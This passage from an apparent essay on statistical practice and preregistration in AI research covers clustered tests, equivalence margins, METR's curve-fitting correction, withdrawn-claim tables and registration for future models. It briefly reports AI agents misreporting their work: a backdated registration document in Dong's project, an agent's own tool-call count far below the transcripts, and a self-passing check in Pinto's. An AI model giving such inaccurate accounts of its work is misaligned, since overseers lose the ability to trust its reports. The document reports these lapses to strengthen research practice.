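The last p-value is below its own threshold, but it does not count as significant because the procedure has already stopped. For the same reason, an adjusted p-value cannot be lower than the one above it.

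The correction works only if it covers every test the team ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies it to all pairs of models, including those the user might leave out of the paper.

Researchers can also require several results to agree. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, ran three language models on the same 465 proposed code changes to see whether reviewing healthier code costs less. They registered a rule that all three estimates had to be negative and at least two of the three confidence intervals had to exclude zero. This rule reduces the chance of a false positive, which accepting any one of the three results would have increased. All three models passed, with costs 3.5% to 6.1% lower for each additional point on a ten-point scale of code quality.

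That registration is slightly weaker because the researchers filed it after the review agents had started running, though before the agent that fixes the code had. Their exploratory analysis later traced the association to the review stage, so the filing date alone does not rule out that early costs influenced the plan.

### A second look at planted defects

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, asked whether AI code reviewers find more bugs if they look twice. Kwon planted a defect in each of eight code files and ran four versions of the review three times per file, giving 24 runs per version. Three versions used Kwon's own software, in which one model looks for errors of logic and another for security problems:

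- **One pass:** the reviewers found the planted defect in 14 of 24 runs.
- **Two passes with shared lists:** each model saw the other's findings before revising its own, and they found the defect in 18 runs.
- **Two passes without sharing:** each model revised its own findings alone, and they found the defect in 22 runs.
- **Octo, an outside tool:** it found the defect in 9 runs, but another 7 produced no findings at all.

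A keyword search decided whether a review had named the planted defect, and a language model separately judged whether each claim in a review was true. To check this judge, Kwon made 12 true claims false with small changes, such as altering a number or a bug's stated location, and mixed them with 12 unchanged true claims. Before the measurement, Kwon sealed the plan for this positive control with a hash and predicted that the judge would catch 40–75% of the false claims. The judge rejected all 12 false claims, accepted 11 of the true ones and abstained on the other.

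The positive control supports the study's low error rates, such as zero false claims out of 178 in the version with shared lists. It does not test the detection counts, which came from the keyword search. Kwon checked those counts post hoc by deriving new keywords from clean copies of the files, and none of 72 verdicts changed.

Kwon first compared the versions with Fisher's exact test, which treats the 24 runs as independent. Two of the four comparisons were significant, at p = 0.017 and p = 0.019. But the three runs on a file usually agreed. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, the reviewers found the defect in all three runs or in none.

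Kwon therefore switched to a permutation test that treats each file as one unit. The test takes the difference between two versions on each file and computes how often random signs would give a total at least as large in magnitude as the observed one. Two passes without sharing beat one pass on five files and tied on three. The five nonzero differences have 32 possible sign combinations, and only two of these, all positive and all negative, give a total that large. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, the lowest possible with five untied files.

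| Comparison | Defects found | Raw p | Clustered p | Clustered p after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes without sharing and one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Two passes with sharing and Octo | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| Two passes without and with sharing | 22 and 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Two passes with sharing and one pass | 18 and 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

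None of the four effects remains significant. Applying Holm's method alone to the raw p-values would have led to the same conclusion, since it raises both of the significant ones to 0.068.

Kwon preregistered the comparisons but added both corrections post hoc. The paper reports the raw and clustered p-values side by side, so readers can see the effect of the change in method. The timing of the corrections matters little here, because they removed the study's main finding and the independence assumption was plainly wrong for these data.

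Kwon's records give another reason to doubt the effect. The reviewers received identical first-pass prompts in all three versions of Kwon's software, but found 14, 15 and 20 defects in that pass. So 6 of the 8 extra detections in the comparison with p = 0.017 were made before the second pass. Within the same runs, the second pass added 3 detections with sharing and 2 without, all in one file. The second pass lost none of the defects found in the first, which is the only claim about detection that Kwon keeps.

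The study was also too small to settle the question. With eight files, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the better version won on about 80% of files and tied on the rest. Kwon estimates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect.

### Showing that a difference is small

Kwon had expected the shared lists to help. The sealed plan attributed any improvement to the second attempt if the versions with and without sharing performed similarly, but it did not define "similarly". When the version without sharing did better (p = 0.245), Kwon withdrew the claim about shared lists but did not conclude that the second attempt had caused any improvement.

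That caution is justified because a large effect can still produce a non-significant result. Even if the 24 runs per version were independent, a rough 95% interval for this comparison would extend from 4 points in favour of sharing to 37 points against it.

To show that a difference is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Gringras, for instance, registered a margin of 2 points for the scaffold study. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as the margin and asking whether the data rule this out in both directions. For an estimated difference d and a margin of 2 points, the researchers calculate

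(2 − d) / standard error and (2 + d) / standard error

If both test statistics exceed 1.645, researchers can claim equivalence at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −2 and +2. The expense-report team used the 95% interval, which is a stricter test.

| Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
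|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −5.0 to 7.0 | No | Not shown |
| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish the first two results, although only the second is evidence of a negligible difference. In the third, the effect is probably real but too small to matter by the team's standard.

Ignoring clusters can lead to a false claim of equivalence as easily as a false claim of an effect. The second result has a standard error of 0.6, which gives values of 2.8 and 3.8. The design effect of 5.5 from the earlier example would raise the standard error to 1.4 and lower the values to 1.2 and 1.6, so the team could no longer claim equivalence.

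Researchers have to fix the equivalence margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval. Kwon had not set a margin for error rates, and so does not claim that the version with shared lists (0 false claims in 178) and Octo (1 in 94) are equally accurate, even though the difference was not significant (p = 0.346).

### METR's correction of March 2026

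A clustered interval reflects the uncertainty from a limited set of tasks, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one such mistake, which affected figures METR had already published.

METR's tests include about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts a task eight times. To calculate confidence intervals, METR resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts. It estimates the time horizon itself by fitting a curve:

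probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure also included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This mattered most for the strongest models, because the test suite has few tasks long enough for their success rate to fall to 50%. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. That is 8 hours if β is 1 and about 9.3 hours if β is 0.9.

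Removing the penalty cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The penalty had tended to raise estimates for strong models and lower them for weak ones, so it also exaggerated the growth between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the results, lists the correction and its date but not its size. METR published the 20% figure on 20 March, about three months before its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

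METR made this correction after publication and without a registered rule, but it treats the penalty as an error rather than one of several defensible options. In the same post, METR also tries changes that are matters of judgement. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Most of the alternative estimates stayed within the published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

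## Reporting the claim as it stood before the controls

METR left a public record of its March correction, but a team can also remove an earlier claim without leaving one. If the team adds a control, rewrites the abstract and deletes the old figure, readers see only the revised version.

Some researchers now also publish the claim as it stood before the controls. They put raw and adjusted values in adjacent columns, list withdrawn claims in a table, label each claim with its status, keep a register of every design, or reanalyse a published result in public.

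### Raw and adjusted values in adjacent columns

Software that feeds long documents to a language model often shortens them first by keeping only some of the sentences. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) tested whether different ways of choosing sentences keep the ones that people highlight. They used 120 web documents, each with highlights from at least 12 readers. A sentence counted as crowd-marked if it was among the 15% with the most highlights.

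Readers tend to highlight sentences that are long or near the start, so a method that keeps the opening of every document will seem to match their choices. The researchers therefore compared each highlighted sentence with others of similar length and position in the same document. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each method kept the highlighted sentences than the comparison sentences when it could keep a fifth of the document.

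| Method | Before matching | After matching | Interval after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by Claude Opus 5 | 26.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 to 27.1 |
| Ranking by GPT-5.4 | 22.4 | 19.6 | 14.8 to 23.9 |
| Opening sentences | 9.7 | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| Longest sentences | 6.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 4.3 |
| LLMLingua-2, a compression tool | 0.2 | 3.8 | −0.9 to 8.6 |

Matching removed nearly all of the apparent agreement for opening sentences but only an eighth of it for GPT-5.4. Readers could not learn this from a statement that the researchers controlled for position and length.

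The columns use different data because 38% of the crowd-marked sentences had no suitable partner and were dropped. Part of the change could come from the smaller sample, and recalculating the raw figure on the remaining sentences would show how much. The loss probably matters little for GPT-5.4, which kept 39.0% of the sentences without a partner and 38.4% of those with one. Kwon's code-review study avoids this problem because its raw and clustered p-values come from the same runs.

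### What the estimator returned on null data

Nakayashiki and Watanabe also tested their method on simulated data in which readers' choices play no part. In 200 simulations, they selected sentences from the real documents using only position and length. The true difference after matching is zero in these simulations, but the estimates varied by chance, and their 97.5th percentile was 5.4 points.

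They first called this figure a "confound floor", meaning an amount of confounding that matching fails to remove. They then ran a version in which position and length had no influence either, and got 6.0 points. That version had no confound left to remove, so the figure can only reflect random variation, and it equals about two standard errors. Readers would have to subtract a floor of 5.4 points from GPT-5.4's 19.6, but they don't need to subtract random variation because the interval in the table already allows for it.

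The simulations also measured how often each method finds an effect that does not exist, against a nominal rate of 2.5%. When selection depended on position and length, adjusting only for position gave a false-positive rate of 20.5% to 36.5%. Matching on both lowered it to 4.5% to 7.0%, still roughly two to three times the nominal rate. The excess false positives matter more for the weak results than for GPT-5.4's, which reached p = 0.0005 in a separate randomization test.

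The researchers fixed the 5.4-point threshold before the final run but after seeing results from simpler controls, so they do not call it pre-registered.

### Tables of withdrawn claims

The confound floor is one of eleven claims that Nakayashiki and Watanabe list as withdrawn, six of which they had already written up. They first claimed that compression discards what readers highlight. Their pre-registered test contradicted this, but they didn't cite the test for two rounds of internal review. They then claimed the opposite and withdrew that too, because position had dominated both results.

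Another earlier claim, that language models beat every other method several times over, depended on which methods were included in the comparison. A 1958 technique based on word frequency reached 8.8 points, and a measure of how many words a sentence shares with the rest of the document reached 9.8. The language models' advantage is therefore about twofold.

Three of the eleven were controls or tables that the researchers built to answer an objection. In the clearest case, they matched sentences on five more simple features of the text, adding one at a time. The estimate fell as low as 12.7 points but ended at 20.0, close to the original 19.6, so the effect seemed to withstand all five controls.

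But most crowd-marked sentences had only a few possible partners (the median was two), so each new requirement mainly removed comparisons. The researchers then took the sentences that had survived all five steps and matched them on position and length alone, which gave 21.0 points. Matching on the five features had therefore changed the result by only about one point. Most of the rise and fall between steps came from the changing sample.

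*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Jiabin Zheng's study of 124,000 ICLR reviews, has a similar table. Zheng wanted to know whether reviewers had changed what they reward in how abstracts are written, but submissions changed over the same years. Zheng therefore compared the human reviews with machine reviews of submissions from 2018 to 2025. The machine reviews were all generated in early 2025 with one model family and one prompt. Their standard was the same for every submission year, so a change in human preferences should appear as a difference between the two trends.

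| Finding on the first run | Check that ended it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the abstract help a paper (+2.22 points) | The search had also matched model names such as GPT-4o | Numbers that report results: +0.016 (p = 0.17) |
| Promotional language hurts (−0.81 points) | 71.8% of the word list was standard vocabulary | Genuinely promotional words: p = 0.27 |
| Words typical of language models hurt | 75.4% of the word list was ordinary vocabulary | Distinctive words: 0.000 (p = 0.98) |
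| Complex vocabulary became a penalty (−0.030) | Control variables | +0.006 (p = 0.63) |
| The pattern of what reviewers reward reversed (r = −0.335) | A bootstrap interval from −0.746 to +0.301 | +0.364 with several years pooled |
| Reviewers increasingly reward varied sentence length | A test of the trend as well as the level | +0.0145, with an interval that includes zero |
| Complex vocabulary affects presentation and soundness scores differently | A control for the number of authors | Presentation: from +0.0192 to −0.0036 |

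In the first three rows, the measure had captured the wrong words, and adding variables to the regression would not have fixed that. Zheng now prints the twenty most frequent matches in context before using any word list or search pattern.

The main remaining finding is that human reviewers stopped rewarding complex general vocabulary while the machine reviewer continued to. The human coefficient fell from +0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025, while the machine coefficient barely changed, from +0.080 to +0.082. The fourth withdrawn finding limits this claim, since the human reward disappeared but did not become a penalty.

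The endpoints also make the decline look steadier than it was. The human coefficient had dropped to +0.018 in 2020 but was back up to +0.080 in 2022. The difference between the human and machine trends over all eight years is better evidence. It was −0.0100 per year (90% interval −0.0158 to −0.0042). Zheng ran the same analysis on 40 random word lists, and none produced a decline as large.

### A result in all 180 comparisons

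Some agent software treats two texts as having the same meaning if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a fixed threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited these checks. In one example, an instruction to withhold a study drug became an instruction to administer it. The software approved the change because the similarity was 0.96, above the threshold of 0.60.

For a time, Frias made a more general headline claim. The study compared reversing an instruction with rewording it, using 20 instructions and nine embedding configurations. In all 180 comparisons, rewording moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversal did, which suggested that embeddings barely register a change of meaning.

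People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured word overlap by dividing the number of words two texts share by the total number of different words in both. Overlap averaged 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for restatements. With overlap held constant, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

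The original count still describes the texts that such software is likely to process, because real edits have the same uneven overlap. The deployed system that Frias tested approved all 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. Frias withdrew the broader claim, however, about what embeddings can represent. The control is post hoc, but the problem was found in a review whose scoring rules Frias had committed before seeing the results.

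### Labels on individual claims

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied whether AI systems that handle financial complaints respond to how people write. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that varied in the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one.

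Priest labels a claim confirmatory if it was pre-registered and tested once on complaints set aside for that purpose. The other labels are secondary (also pre-registered), post hoc and exploratory.

| Claim | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older, college-educated and higher-status styles receive more generous remedies | Confirmatory | 9 of 12 predicted differences appeared |
| One system, Jev, chooses the same remedy for all 36 versions of a complaint | Secondary | 63% or 74% of complaints, depending on which model rewrote them |
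| The group differences are small | Post hoc | At most 0.5 points in the rate of monetary remedies |
| Two versions of one complaint receive different monetary decisions | Post hoc | 2.6% to 6.3% of the time |
| GPT-4o-mini guesses that nearly every writer is young | Exploratory | 96% of versions |

The abstract describes pre-registered hypotheses tested once on held-out complaints, then reports the 0.5 points and the 2.6% to 6.3%. The body of the paper labels both figures post hoc, but someone reading only the abstract, as many do, could think they came from the pre-registered tests. The abstract should therefore include the labels too.

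A confirmatory test also may not answer the practical question. In one registered test, Jev's probability-based scores varied less between versions of a complaint than its single choices did. Priest then compared actual monetary decisions post hoc, holding the share of monetary remedies equal. Two versions received different decisions 3.3% of the time under a rule based on Jev's probabilities and 3.8% of the time under GPT-4o-mini's choices, a difference that could be due to chance.

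The main results left open whether writing style affects Jev less than it affects GPT-4o-mini. An appendix, which gives the time of every registration and run, shows that Priest registered an extension from 1,000 to 4,000 complaints and cancelled it twelve minutes later, reasoning that any difference it could confirm would be smaller than one percentage point. Priest chose the one-point limit after seeing the main results, so readers may reasonably regard the comparison as unfinished.

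The appendix also prints the registered confidence intervals beside corrected ones, because the registered calculation made the intervals too narrow. The interval for this comparison was −0.006 to 0.020 as registered and −0.009 to 0.023 after correction, and both include zero.

### A register of every design

A register can include analyses that never appear in a paper, which labels in the paper cannot cover. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied whether a steering strength chosen in chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. The project's register lists 47 pre-registered designs and shows where to find the procedure for each. The methods appendix describes 25 and companion documents describe 18. Two concern only the project's infrastructure, and Pinto never ran the remaining two. When Pinto first checked the draft methods section against the register,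 the draft described only 10 of the 44 designs registered by then.

A register can still contain a rule that nobody could have applied. Pinto compared 299 registered decision rules with the analysis code. For two of them, both from a completed study, the code could not produce any of the registered outcomes. Pinto then added the missing code, and both predictions held. The paper acknowledges that this was not a blind test, because the data were already known.

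Pinto also reports a failed registered forecast that Gemma-3-12B would need stronger steering as an agent than in chat. The agent reached half of the full effect at 62% of the strength needed in chat. The measure behind the forecast had ranked the earlier models perfectly, but there were at most five.

### Public reanalysis

The same paper revisits Pinto's earlier claim that a model either amplifies steering in an agent or weakens it. Pinto had divided the effect of steering in an agent by its effect in chat and treated the ratio as a fixed property of each model. For the new paper, Pinto copied the calculation from the released code and applied it to new data covering a range of steering strengths. In all five qualifying combinations of model and steering task, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. Because the formula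 was unchanged, readers can attribute the variation to steering strength.

Liu also withdrew the Reddit finding in a separate paper, while readers of Gringras's scaffold study have to compare the blog post with the later version themselves. Nakayashiki and Watanabe had found that language models predict highlights less well than a rule that picks the opening sentences, but they report in their new paper that this result did not replicate on the new documents. Someone who finds only the earlier paper will miss the correction unless the researchers add a note to it.

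### Benefits and objections

When a paper reports both values, readers can judge the size of the correction, check whether the revised claim follows from it, and see how the error arose. Zheng's table shows people who plan to count promotional words in grant applications that a plausible list may consist mostly of ordinary vocabulary. Frias's case shows the risk of writing test examples by hand. Readers could not learn either lesson from the surviving results alone.

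Reporting earlier claims takes space. Pinto devotes a full section to cases in which the study's own numbers were misleading, and moved the full discussion of related work to an appendix because of the nine-page limit. An appendix table with one row per claim takes much less space, and a sentence in the main text can point to it. Teams can also list only claims that reached a draft, a talk or a public page.

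A list of admitted errors may also make a paper look rigorous in a way that nobody can check. Readers cannot tell whether Zheng withdrew seven findings or seventeen. Nakayashiki and Watanabe mention ten rounds of internal review in one place and twelve in another. Frias used language-model agents as reviewers and had them examine only the headline claims.

In Pinto's project, an AI system wrote the registrations, ran the experiments and scored the outcomes, while Pinto set the direction and reviewed the work. One of the project's automated checks was supposed to read a figure's caption but read a different file. The test of that check used the same wrong file, so both passed even though the real caption had lost a note that the result was excluded from the main claims. A later review caught the mistake.

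Researchers can answer part of this objection by making each entry reproducible. Zheng released the scripts behind all seven withdrawals, so readers can rerun them. Readers can use the errors recorded in such a list even though nobody can prove that the list is complete.

The withdrawn claims should not count as support for the remaining ones. If anything, they show that more tests were run than the 23 Zheng corrected for, since several withdrawn analyses, including the one on promotional words, are not among those 23. The correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and it gave the main trend difference an adjusted p-value of 0.013. Adding ten non-significant tests would raise this to only about 0.019, so the main result does not depend on the omission.

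Discredited numbers can also spread once they are in print. "180 of 180" is easier to remember than "29 of 36", and someone could quote Frias's sentence about it without the correction that follows. Researchers can reduce the risk by putting the correction in the same sentence or table row and keeping withdrawn figures out of abstracts and headings. Omitting the number works only if nobody outside the team has seen it. If it is already public, people can keep quoting it, and they can find the correction more easily if it repeats the number.

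The benefits of reporting the original claim outweigh these drawbacks if the claim appeared in an abstract or on a public page and readers can rerun the check. The case is weaker for ideas that were never shared outside the team, where a short description of the mistake may be enough.

### A sample entry

For the last finding in the table, Zheng concluded that presentation and soundness scores do not respond differently to vocabulary once the analysis accounts for the number of authors. The complete entry shows that this control removed the positive coefficient for presentation but made the coefficient for soundness more negative, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.044 to 0.038. The coefficients give the change in score, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in vocabulary complexity. Zheng reports no test of the gap, so the revised claim below describes each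 score separately.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | Papers with more complex general vocabulary in their abstracts receive higher presentation scores but lower soundness scores. |
| Evidence then | ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. Presentation: +0.0192 (90% interval 0.0067 to 0.0317). Soundness: −0.0247 (−0.0372 to −0.0123). |
| Control | Add the number of authors to the regression, because it predicts presentation scores (+0.170) and correlates with vocabulary complexity (+0.124). |
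| Status of the control | Unclear. Zheng lists the controlled analysis among 23 pre-specified tests, but also attributes three withdrawals to a control that should have come first. The paper cites no dated plan, so readers should treat the control as post hoc. |
| Result | Presentation: −0.0036 (−0.0160 to 0.0088). Soundness: −0.0416 (−0.0541 to −0.0292). |
| Revised claim | Papers with more complex general vocabulary in their abstracts receive lower soundness scores. Their presentation scores show no clear difference. |

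## What advance commitment achieves and where it fails

Most of the evidence about the effects of registration comes from psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempt to repeat 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the replications. The project showed the problem that registration is meant to solve, but it did not test whether registration solves it. Journals favour positive results, so some of the original studies were probably published because of a lucky sample, and a registered plan would not have changed that.

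*Preregistration in practice* summarises three later comparisons of registered and ordinary papers, by Schäfer and Schwarz, Scheel and colleagues, and Toth and colleagues.

| Comparison | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results, Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Median effect size, Schäfer and Schwarz | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Positive results, Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Positive results, Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |

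*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites another count, in which 60% of registered reports had null results, five times the rate in regular articles.

Registration may not have caused these differences. Researchers choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful or may test riskier hypotheses. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues consider causal claims difficult to make for this reason, according to *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian's PLOS Blogs account of a Royal Society workshop. The many null results in registered reports could mean that researchers had less room for p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant), or that journals accepted the plans in advance and so published null results that would otherwise not have appeared.

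*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study that reduced the selection problem by comparing papers on similar topics. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 standard papers, and half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. The registered reports scored much higher on rigour and about the same on novelty. These ratings are opinions about quality and do not show whether the findings were true.

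The content of a plan seems to matter more than registering it. Bastian describes an analysis of randomised trials in economics by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, which found similar signs of p-hacking in registered and unregistered trials, but fewer in trials with a full analysis plan. Researchers also have to follow the plan. Aline Claesen and colleagues examined the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Fourteen included analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of those disclosed it. Five left out registered analyses, and two of them explained why.

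Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that researchers can game preregistration even if they write a complete plan and follow it exactly. Results often depend on small design choices, and journals reward findings that contradict earlier ones. A team can therefore look for a design that is likely to give a surprising result and then register it, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". This is easier in AI research, where a team can quickly find a prompt that gives the result it wants before registering it.

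### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to close the loophole. The researcher develops a procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. For example, it could name the providers, a price limit and a maximum rate of unreadable answers. The researcher then runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model released. Nobody can have tuned the prompts to that model, because it was not available at registration.

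Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labelled each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI reviews is 0%. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. No intervention took place between the two days, so the later day should be lower about half the time.

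The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. Some prompts nudged the model towards an answer, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up on which healthier choices were likely. A combination counted as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. For each success, they checked whether the same combination also succeeded on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%).

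The 53% threshold makes the diary result hard to interpret. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, which only 2 of the 44 successes reached. Of all usable diary runs, 24% passed the 53% threshold. If success on one model had no bearing on the next, the protocol would block about 76% of successes, which is close to what they observed. Many of these "manipulations" were probably chance results that any fresh test would have removed. On the reviews, 12% of usable runs passed the threshold but 26% of successes carried over to the next model, so some of those manipulations did persist.

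The researchers also applied the protocol to their own study. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven manipulations had worked on GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. This is a small test with only one pair of models. GPT 5.4 was also missing from the registration's list of pilot models, but the omission did not favor the protocol, since all five manipulations that had worked on GPT 5.3, the model before that, failed on Grok 4.20.

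A dishonest researcher could try to beat the protocol by registering the manipulation with the largest effect so far, or the one that had worked on the most models. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of successes under both strategies. It would offer less protection against someone who registered many plans privately and reported only one. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries make this harder, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. They add that waiting for a newer model without registering anything is not enough, because four of the six models released after their registration could still be manipulated with at least one of the 11 combinations.

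The delay is short. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

### When a real effect differs between models

A protocol could prevent manipulation by blocking every finding, so Thomas and colleagues checked whether theirs preserves real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect about as often as the original model did on resampled diaries.

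This check applies to studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. The effect was in the diaries, so any competent model should have found it. In agent evaluations and interpretability, the claim is usually about the model itself, and a real effect in one model may be absent from the next. In Kwon's memory notes, for example, writing the source and certainty as full sentences clearly helped one Claude model but barely helped the other. Suppose the supervisor sentence has a real effect in 60% of models, and a study detects the effect 90% of the time when it is present. A study of the next model would then detect it only 54% of the time.

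The team with the expense-report agent could register two confirmatory runs, one on the next model and one on the original model with new jobs.

| Original model, new jobs | Next model | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The claim extends to at least one other model |
| Effect | No effect | The claim holds for the original model only |
| No effect | Effect | The team makes no claim until it has tested more models |
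| No effect | No effect | The first result was probably due to tuning or chance |

"No effect" here means equivalence within a registered margin.

The protocol takes more work in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder works only with the model it was trained on, and researchers usually cannot see a closed model's activations. They would have to restrict the eligible models to those with downloadable weights and train new tools for each. Testing on new prompts or word families, like those *HiPACE* froze for its second measure, takes less work but does not show whether the finding extends to other models.

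### The case against compulsory registration

Søgaard and colleagues set out the objections through their two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart's main concern is exploratory work, because many language researchers begin with curiosity about a model instead of a hypothesis. He cites a study of multilingual BERT, an early language model, which found that knowledge transferred between languages even when they used different scripts, and best between languages with similar structure. The researchers could hardly have listed those findings in advance, or even known which properties of languages would matter.

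Zeny replies that exploratory studies would not need to register, and that researchers can revise a plan as they go. Several critics at the workshop Bastian attended assumed the opposite, but the psychologist Moin Syed has called it simply false that registration forbids exploration or locks researchers into their plans. This does not answer Socart's further argument that if reviewers come to treat registration as a badge of honour, supervisors will steer students towards safe questions with predictable answers. Rewording the rules cannot prevent that, because it would result from how people reward registration.

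Socart also argues that registration could make some bad practices worse. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result may feel obliged to defend it. Someone could register an idea quickly to claim it and then never run the study, which would discourage others from trying. If the first results are negative, the researcher has to write a new plan before investigating why, which makes it tempting to keep adjusting the original analysis until it gives a positive result.

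Negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. A researcher needs only one convincing case to show that a technique can help, but would have to test every model, dataset and implementation to show that it never does. Zeny concedes that registration does not make this easier. Registration can still ensure that reviewers judge the study before they know the result.

In the debate, Socart describes Ann and Bob, who both expect method A to beat method B. Ann finds that B is better and publishes this as if she had predicted it, while Bob keeps trying datasets until A wins. Bob's conduct does more damage, and Socart thinks tolerating Ann's would make people less tempted to imitate Bob. Zeny would let Ann relabel her study as exploratory, a change both sides could accept. She could then publish the useful finding without pretending to have predicted it.

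Søgaard and colleagues conclude that reviewers should require registration only for confirmatory studies in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medical or legal applications. Elsewhere, they argue, open code and fast replication correct mistakes easily. By that standard, a company that uses a safety evaluation to decide whether to release a model should register that evaluation. Outsiders often cannot repeat it, because they lack the test set or the company has since replaced the model, so the argument that mistakes are easy to correct does not apply.

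Even willing researchers may find it difficult to plan everything. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* reports that the six doctoral students who tried the forms by Hofman and colleagues struggled to specify some decisions in advance, probably because they normally made them while training the model. Requiring researchers to name every parameter would therefore produce many amendments, which is a reason to register the main comparison and its controls in detail and leave the rest open.

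### Late and unfulfilled registrations

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measures how well language models find faults in code, results and data. An AI agent designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction, and registered each study that called a model before making the first call. One later analysis, part of the work on why the models missed certain faults, was registered a day after its result was computed, in a document that claimed the registration came first. Dong has withdrawn the document and treats the analysis as unregistered, although an earlier amendment had fixed its basic method.

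A time stamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but it doesn't prove that the plan came before the results. In this case the project had also saved the result in its version history, so the two dates could be compared. A team that deleted its early results would leave no such evidence. Dong discloses two other late entries. The project committed one amendment together with the rebuilt test items it was supposed to govern, and another after the pilot readings it covered.

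In *The Civilization Framework*, Guangjun Liu (2026; not the Liu of the Reddit study) registered a study on the Open Science Framework the day before data collection began, but did not follow the plan in full. The study tested whether an agent adopts a wrong answer sent by another agent. Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 54.2% of trials when it could search the web but not open pages or run code, and in 4.2% when it could do all three. The registered plan called for two people to code the answers independently. Only one did, with Liu settling nine doubtful cases, so readers cannot tell how far two coders would have agreed.

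The registration also required that fewer than 5% of trials in each condition exceed a limit on tool calls. The study met this requirement by the model's own count, but the transcripts showed that 15.5% of trials had gone over the limit and that eight of the nine groups failed the requirement. Liu should then have run no hypothesis tests under the registered rule, but the scoring code had already run them. Liu reports the tests as a declared deviation and labels every result exploratory.

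The label is correct under the rule, but the failed check only slightly weakens the comparison between 54.2% and 4.2%. The restricted agents never opened a page or ran code, so the main difference between the conditions remained, and a few extra searches should have helped them spot the wrong answer. The failure matters more for the replication, in which Liu plans to enforce the limit in software.

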